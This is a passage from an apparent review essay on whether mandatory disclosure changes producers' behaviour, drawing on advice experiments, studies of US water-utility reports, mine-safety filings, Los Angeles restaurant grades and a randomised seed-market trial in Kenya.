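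Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman themselves doubt that the effect will last if it depends on producers misjudging how buyers respond. A restaurant chain can see from its sales whether customers have switched to salads. A utility's customers keep paying whatever they think of its report, so it has no comparable signal. Its mistake could therefore last longer. The effect should be strongest soon after a rule begins and fade fastest where sellers get quick feedback.

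### Advisors who could refuse a conflict of interest

The most direct experiments on how disclosers behave concern advice. A professional has a conflict of interest when a personal interest competes with their duty to a client, as when a doctor earns a fee for enrolling patients in a trial. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments on what people do when they must disclose such a conflict.

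In all three, an advisor saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in. An advisee saw only nine of the dots, received the advisor's suggestion and estimated how many of the 900 were filled in, winning $5 for coming within ten of the right number. The researchers told some advisors that the advisee would see how the advisor was paid, and told others that this would stay hidden.

In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, advisors could not avoid the conflict of interest. They earned $5 if the advisee's estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by 100 dots or more. The average suggestion was 29 dots above the true number of 409 when the payment stayed hidden, and 92 above when advisors had to disclose it. Advisees trusted the advice less after disclosure but still relied on it heavily, and their estimates averaged 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without disclosure.

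In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisors could choose to earn $10 if the advisee overshot by at least 100 dots, or refuse that conflict of interest and earn $5 if the advisee was accurate. Without disclosure, 63 per cent accepted the conflict, compared with 33 per cent of those who would have to disclose it. The average suggestion was now worse without disclosure (62 dots too high) than with it (8 dots too high). Disclosure also raised the share of advisees who got within ten dots of the answer from 14 to 35 per cent.

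The third experiment repeated this with 248 university alumni as advisors and added a group who could decide whether to disclose. Thirty-nine per cent of advisors accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden, 16 per cent when they had to disclose it and 24 per cent when disclosure was voluntary. Every advisor in the voluntary group who refused the conflict told the advisee they had done so. Under the experiment's rules, advisees also learned when an advisor in this group had disclosed nothing, which made silence much harder to miss than it is in most markets.

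Money does not seem to explain these choices. In the second experiment, advisors who refused the conflict earned $1.79 on average, and those who accepted it earned $3.33. Even among those who had to disclose, the ones who took the conflict earned more. Because advisors sorted themselves, this does not show what a particular person would have earned by choosing differently. But most of those who refused gave an ethical reason, such as wanting to be honest with the advisee. (People like to give researchers ethical reasons, so their explanations deserve some caution.)

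In these experiments, every advisee who received a disclosure saw it. The results therefore show that people will give up a profitable conflict of interest rather than admit it to a reader, but they do not show whether people would do the same if nobody read the disclosure. This supports the telltale heart effect only in part. To test the rest, researchers would need advisors who expect their disclosures to be read and advisees who do not read them.

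### Advisors who could not refuse

The bad result in Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment had precedent. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could make advice more biased, and gave two reasons. One is moral licensing, where advisors who have warned their audience feel less obliged to be fair to it. The other is strategic exaggeration, where advisors who expect the audience to discount their advice inflate it to compensate.

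Their experiment used jars of coins. In his dissertation, which has the same title as the paper and describes the study in full, Cain reports that 147 students took part. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Some advisors earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was too high. Estimators were told about this conflict of interest in only one of the groups that had it.

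The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors without a conflict suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16 and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were off by $6.69 on average, compared with $5.14 when the conflict was hidden. They also earned less, and their advisors more, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

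The coin jars were a flawed test because people tended to undervalue them, so exaggerated advice sometimes moved an estimate closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 261 people and the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which advisors could guess reasonably well. Each estimator kept the same advisor for four houses, and before the last two, both learned how the earlier estimates had turned out. Advisors still exaggerated despite the continuing relationship and feedback. The houses had sold for about $190,400 on average, but advisors with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394.

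*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined strategic exaggeration and moral licensing separately, and found mixed evidence for strategic exaggeration. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that many advisors who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group held back for fear of being too obvious. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. People judged it less unethical to mislead somebody about the number of jelly beans in a jar if that person knew about the advisor's bonus.

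FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* page, part of a catalogue of repeated studies, lists a 2019 direct replication by Sunita Sah as successful. Advisors again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose, but Sah found little or no support for the idea that disclosure made advisees less accurate or led them to discount the advice more.

Disclosure can also harm people by pressuring them to follow bad advice, but only if they read the disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe an experiment in which advisors could win a prize by persuading people to choose the worse of two lotteries. Of those who received this bad advice, 52 per cent followed it when the conflict of interest was hidden, and 81 per cent when the advisor disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt awkward refusing it because that would suggest they thought the advisor was corrupt.

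Moral licensing, by contrast, depends on a company believing that its audience has been warned, which it can believe even if nobody has opened the document. Imagining an audience may therefore make some producers more careful but give others an excuse to be less careful.

### Why the experiments disagree

The clearest difference between the experiments is whether advisors could avoid having anything to disclose.

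| Experiment | Could advisors refuse the conflict? | Correct answer | Average advice without disclosure | Average advice with compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars | No | $18.16 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| House prices | No | $190,400 | $236,137 | $255,394 |
| Dots, first experiment | No | 409 | 438 | 501 |
| Dots, second experiment | Yes | 455 | 517 | 463 |
| Dots, third experiment | Yes | 455 | 512 | 478 |

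The averages in the last two rows include advisors who refused the conflict and so had no reason to exaggerate. Most of the improvement came from more advisors refusing. Those who accepted a conflict and disclosed it still gave biased advice, though in the second dots experiment their advice was not significantly worse than that of advisors whose conflict stayed hidden. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to excuse themselves for a conflict they have chosen. That is plausible, but only 17 advisors in the second dots experiment chose a conflict they had to disclose, too few to rule out moral licensing.

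Disclosure also seems more likely to reduce bias when someone can prove that the advisor lied. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) examines experiments in which disclosure reduced bias even though advisors could not avoid their conflicts. In one, by Koch and Schmidt, advisors knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback often revealed that their advice had fallen outside it. In another, by Church and Kuang, an advisee could start a process that automatically punished any advisor who had given false advice. By contrast, advisors in the coin-jar study had a wide range and could always claim an honest mistake.

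Cain helped run the studies that he and Banker defend, so he is not a neutral judge, but the distinction fits the deterrence condition. Disclosure draws attention to a possible lie, which is a threat only if someone can then show that it was a lie. Church and Kuang themselves acknowledged that in many real settings bad advice may look the same as bad luck.

Professional norms may matter as well. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where people thought advisors should put clients first, and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. Cain and Banker object that in some of these experiments the medical advisors knew for certain which option was better, while the financial advisors had room for doubt. They argue that when Sah removed this difference, the results showed only that medical norms reduce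 deliberate lying. In their view, most biased doctors have persuaded themselves that the profitable treatment is also the best one, so they are not lying.

Competition does not clearly solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients.

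Unlike all of these disclosures, a product report describes the quality of what is being sold. The advisors disclosed a motive for giving bad advice, but not how bad the advice was. A water report gives the arsenic level, so a utility that let the level rise would have to publish the evidence. Moral licensing is therefore a greater danger for qualities that the report leaves out.

Most producers can also pay to change what they have to disclose. A utility with too much arsenic in its water can install treatment, like the advisors who could refuse a conflict of interest. A small utility that draws on a contaminated well and can't afford treatment is closer to the advisors who could not refuse one. But Cain warns that people may go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that require a disclosure, while leaving the underlying problem in place. A utility, for example, might find a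 sampling schedule that misses the worst days. Sah and Loewenstein's advisors could not do this, since the only way to have nothing to declare was to give up the conflict.

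## Did producers change when disclosure became compulsory?

To measure what a disclosure rule did, researchers must estimate what producers would have done without it. Their usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a new rule with the change in a group that isn't. Suppose filter makers in one state must start publishing test results, and their defects fall from ten per thousand filters to six. In the next state, which has no such rule, defects fall from nine to eight. The rule's estimated effect is a fall of three per thousand, because defects would probably have fallen by one per thousand without it. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can check directly.

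Researchers have used this method to study American water utilities, mines and restaurants. Water reports come closest to an unread disclosure, since at most about a third of households say they read them. Restaurant grades, by contrast, hang in the window, where diners can see them.

### The rule for water reports

In 1996, Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require water systems to publish yearly reports. Each report must list any standard that the system has broken and explain how this could affect people's health. The first reports came out in July 1999 and covered 1998.

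Larger water systems had to do more to distribute their reports. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) gives the size thresholds and the number of systems in each group.

| Customers served | Share of systems | What the system had to do with its report |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 55% | Provide it on request |
| 501 to 9,999 | 36% | Publish it locally, for example in a newspaper |
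| 10,000 to 99,999 | 8% | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | 1% | Mail it and post it online |

All community water systems, even the smallest, had to start compiling reports at the same time, so there is no comparison group of community systems without that duty. Researchers can only compare systems by how widely they had to distribute their reports.

### Mailed reports in Massachusetts

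The first study of the rule was Bennear and Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), which covered 517 Massachusetts systems from 1990 to 2003. The rule led larger utilities, which had to mail their reports, to reduce their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 per cent.

Before 1998 a large Massachusetts supplier broke a drinking-water rule about once every two years, according to Bennear and Olmstead in a later commentary on their research. At that rate it would have had five violations in a decade, and the requirement to mail customers a report would have cut this to about three. The comparison group was smaller suppliers, which had to write the same report but only make it available, so the estimate is for the effect of mailing alone.

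In the commentary, Bennear and Olmstead thought the utilities had most likely responded to political pressure, because a utility that mails bad news to every household may expect complaints. They doubted that the utilities had learned anything from writing the reports, since the utilities already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state.

### The national estimate

Fifteen years later the same two economists, now with Baker, repeated the study for the whole country and reached a different view of the cause. They used federal records on 46,900 community systems from 1990 to 2001. They stopped at 2001 because new standards began to apply in 2002, some at different times for systems of different sizes, and small systems had particular trouble complying. The Massachusetts data run two years longer, which may have made the small systems a poorer comparison in that study.

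Baker and colleagues looked only at health-related violations, such as too much of a contaminant or a failure to treat the water properly. They paired each system serving more than 500 people with one serving 500 or fewer that was in the same region, had the same type of water source and owner, and had a similar number of violations before 1998.

| Average health violations per system per year | Before 1998 | From 1998 |
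|---|---|---|
| Systems serving more than 500 | 0.127 | 0.103 |
| Matched systems serving 500 or fewer | 0.117 | 0.132 |

The gap between the two changes is 0.039 violations a year, allowing for rounding. A fuller model that adjusts for system size and for whatever else changed in each state each year gives the same figure. This is 33 per cent of the larger systems' average over the whole period, which was 0.119 violations a year. The margin of error is wide, from about 13 to 53 per cent.

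The effect is about one fewer violation every 26 years for each system, or about 800 fewer a year across the roughly 21,000 systems above the threshold.

However, about two-fifths of the gap arises because the small systems got worse. The larger systems' violations fell by about 18 per cent. The rest of the 33 per cent is an effect of the rule only if larger systems would otherwise have deteriorated as the small ones did. They may have been better placed to avoid that, because they have more staff and can spread the cost of treatment over more customers.

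Baker and colleagues checked whether the two groups were already diverging before the rule took effect. They pretended that it had begun in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997 and found no effect in the years before the real rule. An earlier trend is therefore an unlikely explanation, though something else that began to affect small systems around 1998 could still explain the result.

### Whether the method of disclosure mattered

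Baker and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself, rather than its format, probably drove the response, but their comparison does not fully support this. The small systems also had to compile a report and give it to anyone who asked, so the 33 per cent measures the difference between publishing a report more widely and providing it only on request. If having to compile a report reduced violations by the same amount in all systems, the comparison would not detect it.

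They also estimated the added effect of the duties to mail reports and to post them online, with mixed results. They compared systems on either side of each threshold in separate models. They also used a single model to compare all the larger systems with those serving 500 or fewer people.

| Duty | Change in yearly violations, separate models | Change in yearly violations, single model |
|---|---|---|
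| Publish locally | −0.039 | −0.036 |
| Mail | −0.004 (not significant) | −0.018 |
| Post online | −0.059 | +0.001 (not significant) |

In the single model, the figures for mailing and posting are effects on top of the effect of publishing. Mailing helps only in that model, while posting online helps only in the separate ones. Only 415 systems were large enough to have to post their reports, which is a reason for caution, especially about the large online effect.

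The national study therefore agrees with the Massachusetts study less closely than their similar percentages suggest. The national figure of about a third is the effect of publishing reports, while the Massachusetts figure is the effect of mailing them. The national model that isolates mailing shows almost no effect.

One of Baker and colleagues' checks may explain part of the disagreement. They dropped the 4,147 systems that served 10,000 people or more, leaving a comparison between systems that had to publish locally and systems that had to provide a report on request. The effect remained in the simpler version of their model but disappeared in their preferred version. They suggest that the larger systems may contribute substantially to the main result. Those systems all had to mail their reports, so mailing could explain part of the national figure after all. Size could also explain it,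 since large utilities can more easily pay for new equipment once they have decided to improve.

Together, the two studies give reasonable evidence that utilities required to send out their reports had fewer recorded violations than if they had only been required to keep them available. The studies leave unclear how much effect a newspaper notice has without a mailing.

### Why the utilities responded

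Customers could hardly have punished a utility by buying less water. Nearly all the systems are local monopolies, half are publicly owned, and most of the private ones are not-for-profit. Some households switch to bottled water after a violation, but Baker and colleagues estimate that people drink only about 3 per cent of the water they use at home, so a utility would sell almost as much water even if every customer switched.

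Baker and colleagues also doubt that political pressure caused the effect. If it had, utilities should have responded more where customers were better placed to complain, but the researchers found no consistent pattern by income, race, education or support for the Democratic Party in the surrounding county. The effect also lasted through 2001, which is consistent with utilities having permanently improved how they treated water. The researchers therefore think utilities most likely learned from the process and improved their operations, though the study had no data on what individual utilities did.

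This reverses what Bennear and Olmstead had written about Massachusetts, but their earlier objection still applies. Baker and colleagues accept that utilities did not learn of violations from the new reports, but they distinguish knowing about a violation from learning how to fix it. A manager who has to explain a problem to the public might pay more attention to solving it. Small systems had to compile reports too, however, so if compiling them taught managers how to fix violations, the comparison should have cancelled out much of the effect.

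The test for political pressure is also rather imprecise. Baker and colleagues did not know the boundaries of each water system, so they used county averages, which gave a rich suburb and a poor town in the same county the same figures. American counties average about 50 public water systems each, including those in places such as schools and campgrounds. Utility managers might also fear complaints equally in rich and poor places, in which case there would be no pattern to find.

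The estimated effect is already present in 1998, before any utility had sent out a report. This timing suggests that utilities improved because they expected people to read the reports, which would include anything that went wrong in 1998 when they came out the next year. Customers could not yet have complained about the reports, and managers could not yet have learned much from compiling them.

That audience may have been real. A mayor or a local reporter can put pressure on a utility even if few customers read its report, and half of these utilities belong to governments. The regulator is a less likely audience, because it already knew about the violations. Or managers may have overestimated the public's interest, which would be the telltale heart effect. The measured effect did not fade over three rounds of reports, but that could happen even with an imagined audience, because a utility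 that has bought a filter will keep using it after its managers learn that few people are reading. Nobody asked the managers how many readers they expected, so we cannot tell from these studies whether the audience was real or imagined.

### Whether the water got cleaner

A violation is a legal event, so the number of violations can fall while the water stays the same. The federal database is also incomplete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, estimated that states correctly passed on 76 per cent of health violations to EPA, but only about 16 per cent of violations of the monitoring and reporting rules. Random gaps would make an effect harder to detect, but non-random gaps are a bigger worry. A utility that fears a bad result could skip the test, and the violation for skipping it would probably never reach the database.

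Utilities can also test strategically. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in no more than 5 per cent of a month's samples, and a utility has found them in three out of 50, or 6 per cent. If it takes ten more samples and all are clean, it has three out of 60, or exactly 5 per cent, and no violation to report, though the water is no cleaner. In earlier work with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found that utilities did sample strategically to avoid violations. That work took a year of collecting paper records in Massachusetts, which Baker and colleagues could not repeat for the more than 46,000 systems they studied. Some of the 33 per cent may therefore come from strategic sampling rather than cleaner water.

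A utility could also word its report so reassuringly that readers overlook a violation. This would weaken any pressure from customers, but it would not reduce the violation count that these studies rely on.

Baker and colleagues also tested for another way utilities could improve their figures without improving the water. Chlorine kills bacteria, but it also reacts with material in the water to form by-products, some of which may cause cancer. A utility might add more chlorine to avoid an embarrassing bacterial violation, and accept more by-products. The researchers found that bacterial violations fell without any rise in by-product violations. But the data set contained only 642 by-product violations, and the main chemicals produced by two alternative disinfectants had no legal limit until 2002, so a switch to those disinfectants would not have shown up.

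Actual measurements of contamination would be better evidence. Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Water Works*, collected 266 million readings on 1,250 pollutants from 48 states. The share of readings above current health standards fell by half between 2003 and 2019. American tap water has clearly improved by this measure, but the period starts five years after the reporting rule took effect, so the fall can't tell us whether the reports helped. (There are sparser readings from before 2003, which also show a decline.)

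Keiser and colleagues estimate the effect of loans to water systems, not of reports. A loan under the Safe Drinking Water Act reduced the share of readings above health standards by nearly 10 per cent, and a loan aimed at a particular pollutant reduced that pollutant's share by 36 per cent. Congress was already subsidising loans in the late 1990s, so if larger systems were better at getting them, some of the improvement that the disclosure studies found in those systems may have come from the loans. Comparing actual readings from systems above and below the size thresholds around 1998 would be a much better test, if enough early readings survive.

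### Mine-safety records in financial reports

The water rule gave customers a report they had not had before. A later rule for mines required companies to repeat information that was already public, which makes it easier to see whether an audience affects what producers do.

On 5 April 2010 an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd–Frank Act, a law about banks and financial markets that Congress passed the same year. The section required companies that own American mines and file reports with the SEC to include their mines' serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in those reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger at a mine, the company had to announce it on Form 8-K within four business days.

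The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration had posted these records on its website since 2000. It usually posted inspection results within 24 hours, well before a company had to file its 8-K, but few people visited the site. The agency listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary, so outsiders had to work out which company was responsible. The financial reports grouped the records under the parent company's name, and its top managers had to sign the reports.

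*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares the mines of 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners do not file with the SEC. Using data from 2002 to 2013, it estimates that the rule reduced safety citations per hour of inspection by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, which summarises the version later published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, reports falls in both but gives no percentages.

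Lesser citations, which companies did not have to disclose, fell along with serious ones. If inspectors had been downgrading serious citations, the number of lesser ones should have risen. Inspectors might have become more lenient because managers had more reason to argue for a lesser citation once a serious one would appear in their company's financial report.

The injury figures are stronger evidence because they measure what the rule was meant to prevent. The researchers counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, which are hard to hide. The mines under the rule averaged about 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 people work in a year. A 13 per cent fall means about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 workers.

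Output per hour at the safer mines fell by 7.1 per cent compared with other coal mines. Christensen and colleagues estimate that this cost about 0.9 per cent of revenue. They assume that a miner earns $25 an hour and produces four tons of coal an hour, which sell for $50 a ton. Wages are then 12.5 per cent of revenue, and 7.1 per cent of that is about 0.9 per cent. The fall in output makes it harder to dismiss the safety gains as a change in paperwork, because a company that was only managing its citations would have had little reason to mine more slowly.

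The greatest difficulty is that Congress acted because of a disaster. Public anger after Upper Big Branch may have worried publicly traded companies more than it worried private owners, in which case the traded companies' mines might have become safer without any disclosure. Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier disaster, in 2006, after which Congress passed a safety law that applied to every mine. The two groups of mines did not respond differently then, and they had followed similar trends before 2010. This check addresses the right problem, but it relies on only one earlier disaster.

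### What investors did with the mine records

The new filings seem to have affected share prices, although the evidence is weaker than it is for injuries. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41 per cent compared with the market over the two days beginning with an 8-K about imminent danger. This result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. If the filings had no effect, a change at least this large would occur by chance up to one time in ten.

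The differences in returns between filings are more persuasive than the average return. Shares fell by 0.77 per cent after filings about coal mines, which are more dangerous, and by an insignificant 0.14 per cent after filings about other mines. When a company filed more than once, its shares fell by about 2 per cent after the first filing and by about half a per cent after later ones. The larger fall after the first filing is what we would expect if investors learned from it that the company had a safety problem.

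Christensen and colleagues also looked at how investors reacted to these danger orders. Before the rule, when the orders appeared only on the agency's website, share prices hardly moved in the five days after the 551 orders they found. After the rule, when companies also had to file an 8-K, shares fell by an average of 0.70 per cent over five days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in a company in quarters when it filed one of these forms, and funds that described themselves as socially responsible reduced them most.

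The share-price reaction to the 8-Ks contrasts with the slow reaction to annual reports that Cohen and colleagues found. An 8-K is a separate announcement of a single event, while Baxter's warning about its pumps was a change of wording in a long annual report. Investors may find the shorter document easier to notice. The reaction to the 8-Ks would be hard to explain if nobody had read them.

The mine study therefore supports the explanation that producers change when some readers, in this case investors, can punish them. The agency already had the records, so the rule did not help it to catch anyone. Mine operators already knew about their citations, so they had little to learn from measuring them. But senior managers at a large company may not have looked closely at each subsidiary's safety record until they had to sign for it. Some may also have been ashamed to see it in their own annual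 report. About three-quarters of the companies filed no 8-K between 2010 and 2014, so if fear of investors changed their behaviour, most of them feared something that had not yet happened to them.

The rule also made it easy for anyone to check a company's statements against the agency's database. This should have discouraged false figures, but it does not explain why mines became safer.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

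In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as letter grades in their windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not been able to see the results.

The best-known study of the grades, Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), estimated that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had no relation to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A earned about 5 per cent more than it would have with a B, or about $20,000 a year for a restaurant with annual sales of $400,000.

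Some cities in the county did not immediately make restaurants display their cards. Where display was still voluntary, hygiene improved nearly as much as where it was compulsory. This could be an example of unraveling, but Jin and Leslie also suggest that restaurants expected their city to make display compulsory soon.

Inspectors may be more generous when a grade is at stake, so higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie therefore compared hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food with admissions for other digestive illnesses, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, between 1995 and 1999. They concluded that the grade cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent.

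This finding became one of the most influential in the study of disclosure. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who think most disclosure laws fail, once described the grades as an effective example of simplification.

### The salmonella outbreak

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the same hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009. It also added reports of confirmed infections, which are much more numerous than hospital admissions. The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked in the mid-1990s. Its main cause appears to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with stricter testing and vaccination, and infections fell.

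Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, just after the peak in Los Angeles, so they covered much of the decline but not the rise before it. Neighboring Orange County did not grade restaurants.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
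| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of grading in Los Angeles, cases fell by about 20 per cent there and 41 per cent in Orange County, which had no grades. Ho and colleagues ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had adopted the grades and Los Angeles had not. The model estimated about as large an effect for this imaginary policy as for the real one.

Ho and colleagues also found a mistake in the model. It let foodborne and other digestive illnesses follow different trends in Los Angeles, but forced them to follow the same trend in the comparison area. This matters most when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. Foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in logarithms, or about 17 per cent, in both places. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the rest of the region. The model averaged the fall and rise in the rest of the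 region into a fall of 0.05 for both kinds of illness. Los Angeles then seemed to have an unusually large fall in foodborne illness and an unusually large rise in the other kind, and the difference, about 0.28, appeared as the effect of grading. When Ho and colleagues let each kind of illness follow its own trend in both places, the estimated effect was roughly zero.

Correcting the mistake weakens the result less when the comparison is with all of California, as in the original study. Over the original years, the estimated effect of compulsory grades shrinks from 0.31 to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. It loses significance once the researchers add campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that Jin and Leslie left out. The argument against the 20 per cent figure therefore depends mainly on the outbreak and on which part of California makes a fair comparison.

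Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They wrote that hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading may also have improved kitchens in neighbouring counties. A restaurant chain, for example, might apply the same hygiene rules at all its branches in the region.

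Spillovers would have to be remarkably strong to explain why infections in Orange County fell twice as fast in 1998 as in Los Angeles, where the policy was. By Jin and Leslie's own count, the average Los Angeles restaurant also had not yet received a card for about 85 per cent of the first quarter of 1998. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding only two earlier years to the new analysis removes any evidence of an effect on admissions. Central and northern California largely escaped the outbreak, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in Los Angeles without grades. The 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions is therefore not reliable evidence that disclosure works.

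Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding still supports the explanation that informed buyers gave restaurants a good financial reason to be clean, since diners could see the grades and easily eat somewhere else. But Jin and Leslie had used the hospital admissions to show that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. Without the hospital evidence, the Los Angeles study has good evidence that buyers responded but weaker evidence that producers did.

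## What do sellers do when some buyers learn to check a label?

In the studies of water, mines and restaurants, something else happened at about the same time as each disclosure rule and may have affected one group of producers more than the other. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide which markets get a change and which serve as the comparison. With enough markets, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured.

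Researchers can seldom randomize who is subject to a national disclosure law. But in Kenya, China and Uganda, they have given buyers in some markets a better way to judge quality and then observed how sellers responded.

### Maize seed in Kenya

Kenyan farmers usually buy hybrid maize seed in closed packets. They see the results only once or twice a year, and bad weather can also cause a poor harvest, so they learn slowly which seed is bad. The Kenya Plant Health Inspectorate Service tests every lot before sale and certifies only those in which more than 90 per cent of the seeds germinate. It has little capacity to check the seed afterwards in warehouses and village shops. Since 2018 every packet has also needed a sticker with a scratch-off code. A farmer who texts the code gets back details such as the packaging date, and a warning if somebody has used the code before.

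*Can informed buyers improve goods quality?* (Hsu and Wambugu, 2024) reports a trial in 282 rural market areas in western Kenya. Just before the main planting season of 2020, the research team taught people in 136 randomly chosen areas to look for the sticker and other markers, such as a lot number and a valid expiry date. In an average market, the team trained 82 adults face to face and handed out 174 flyers, which they estimate reached a fifth of local seed customers. The other 146 areas got no training.

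Over three planting seasons, researchers posing as farmers then bought seed in these markets. They asked for something popular or cheap and let the seller choose the packet. A laboratory tested how well the seed germinated. Because the researchers behaved like uninformed buyers, the test results show whether training some farmers also helped the rest.

The markers were worth checking. Of the packets the shoppers saw, 43 per cent lacked at least one marker, most often a valid expiry date. In the comparison markets, about 93 per cent of seeds from packets with every marker germinated, compared with 88 per cent from those missing at least one, a difference a farmer would struggle to notice in a field.

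| Outcome | Comparison markets | Estimated effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Households that said they could check seed quality | 18% | +19 points |
| Households that bought hybrid seed in the local market | 31% | −5 points |
| Households that bought hybrid seed elsewhere | 27% | +7 points |
| Maize harvested per acre | 847 kg | +55 kg |
| Packets on sale with every marker | 57% | +1 point (not significant) |
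| Seeds that germinated | 91.8% | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Price of a 2 kg packet | 481 shillings | +0.4 shillings (not significant) |
| Hybrid seed sellers per market | 1.58 | −0.27 (significant only at the 10% level) |

Training helped the farmers who received it. The estimated harvest gain is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 13 per cent, and it relies on what farmers reported by phone. But the training cost only about $2 a person, and Hsu and Wambugu calculate that a 1 per cent rise in productivity would have paid for it.

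The farmers who did not get the training seem to have gained nothing. Sellers sold the secret shoppers seed of the same quality at the same price as before. A large improvement is unlikely, since the margin of error excludes a rise of more than about seven percentage points in the share of packets with every marker.

Instead, some sellers stopped selling seed. The number of sellers per market fell by 17 per cent, mostly from the second season onwards. *Consumer information to reduce counterfeit agricultural goods in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports this fall without qualification, but it is one of the weaker results. The margin of error runs from roughly no change to a loss of one seller in three. A separate survey of 425 sellers also suggested that some left in the second season, but the effect was not statistically significant.

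The size of the effect is also a little hard to explain. Trained households cut their local purchases by 16 per cent. If a fifth of all customers had responded as strongly, a seller would have lost about 3 per cent of its seed sales. Only a shop that barely made money on seed would stop selling it over such a small loss, unless the advice had spread well beyond the people who got a flyer, or sellers expected it to.

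Fear of officials probably had little to do with it. In half of the trained markets, the team also encouraged farmers to report bad seed to the authorities and explained how to do so anonymously. In the later surveys, only two people said they had reported any.

### Why a seller might quit rather than improve

Hsu and Wambugu explain the exits with a model of a market that has one seller, as the median market in their sample did. The seller charges *p* for a packet of seed. Poor seed costs the seller *c* a packet, and good seed costs *d* more. Selling seed also has a fixed cost *F* each season, which includes the profit the seller could have made by using the shelf for something else. A share *θ* of the *N* customers are informed and go to town if the local seed is poor. The rest buy whatever the shop has.

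A season of selling poor seed therefore earns

(*p* − *c*)(1 − *θ*)*N* − *F*,

and a season of selling good seed earns

(*p* − *c* − *d*)*N* − *F*.

Good seed is the more profitable of the two once *θ* is above *d*/(*p* − *c*), which is the informed-minority condition in different letters. The fixed cost adds a second threshold. Poor seed loses money once *θ* is above 1 − *F*/((*p* − *c*)*N*), and the seller then has to improve or quit. As the informed share grows, the seller will improve only if

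*d* < (*p* − *c*) − *F*/*N*.

The extra cost of good seed must be less than the profit on a packet of poor seed after the fixed cost is spread over all customers.

Suppose a shop has 100 customers, sells packets for $5, pays $3 for poor ones and has a fixed cost of $120 a season.

| Informed customers | Profit from poor seed | Profit from good seed costing $0.50 more | Profit from good seed costing $1 more |
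|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80 | $30 | −$20 |
| 25% | $30 | $30 | −$20 |
| 40% | $0 | $30 | −$20 |
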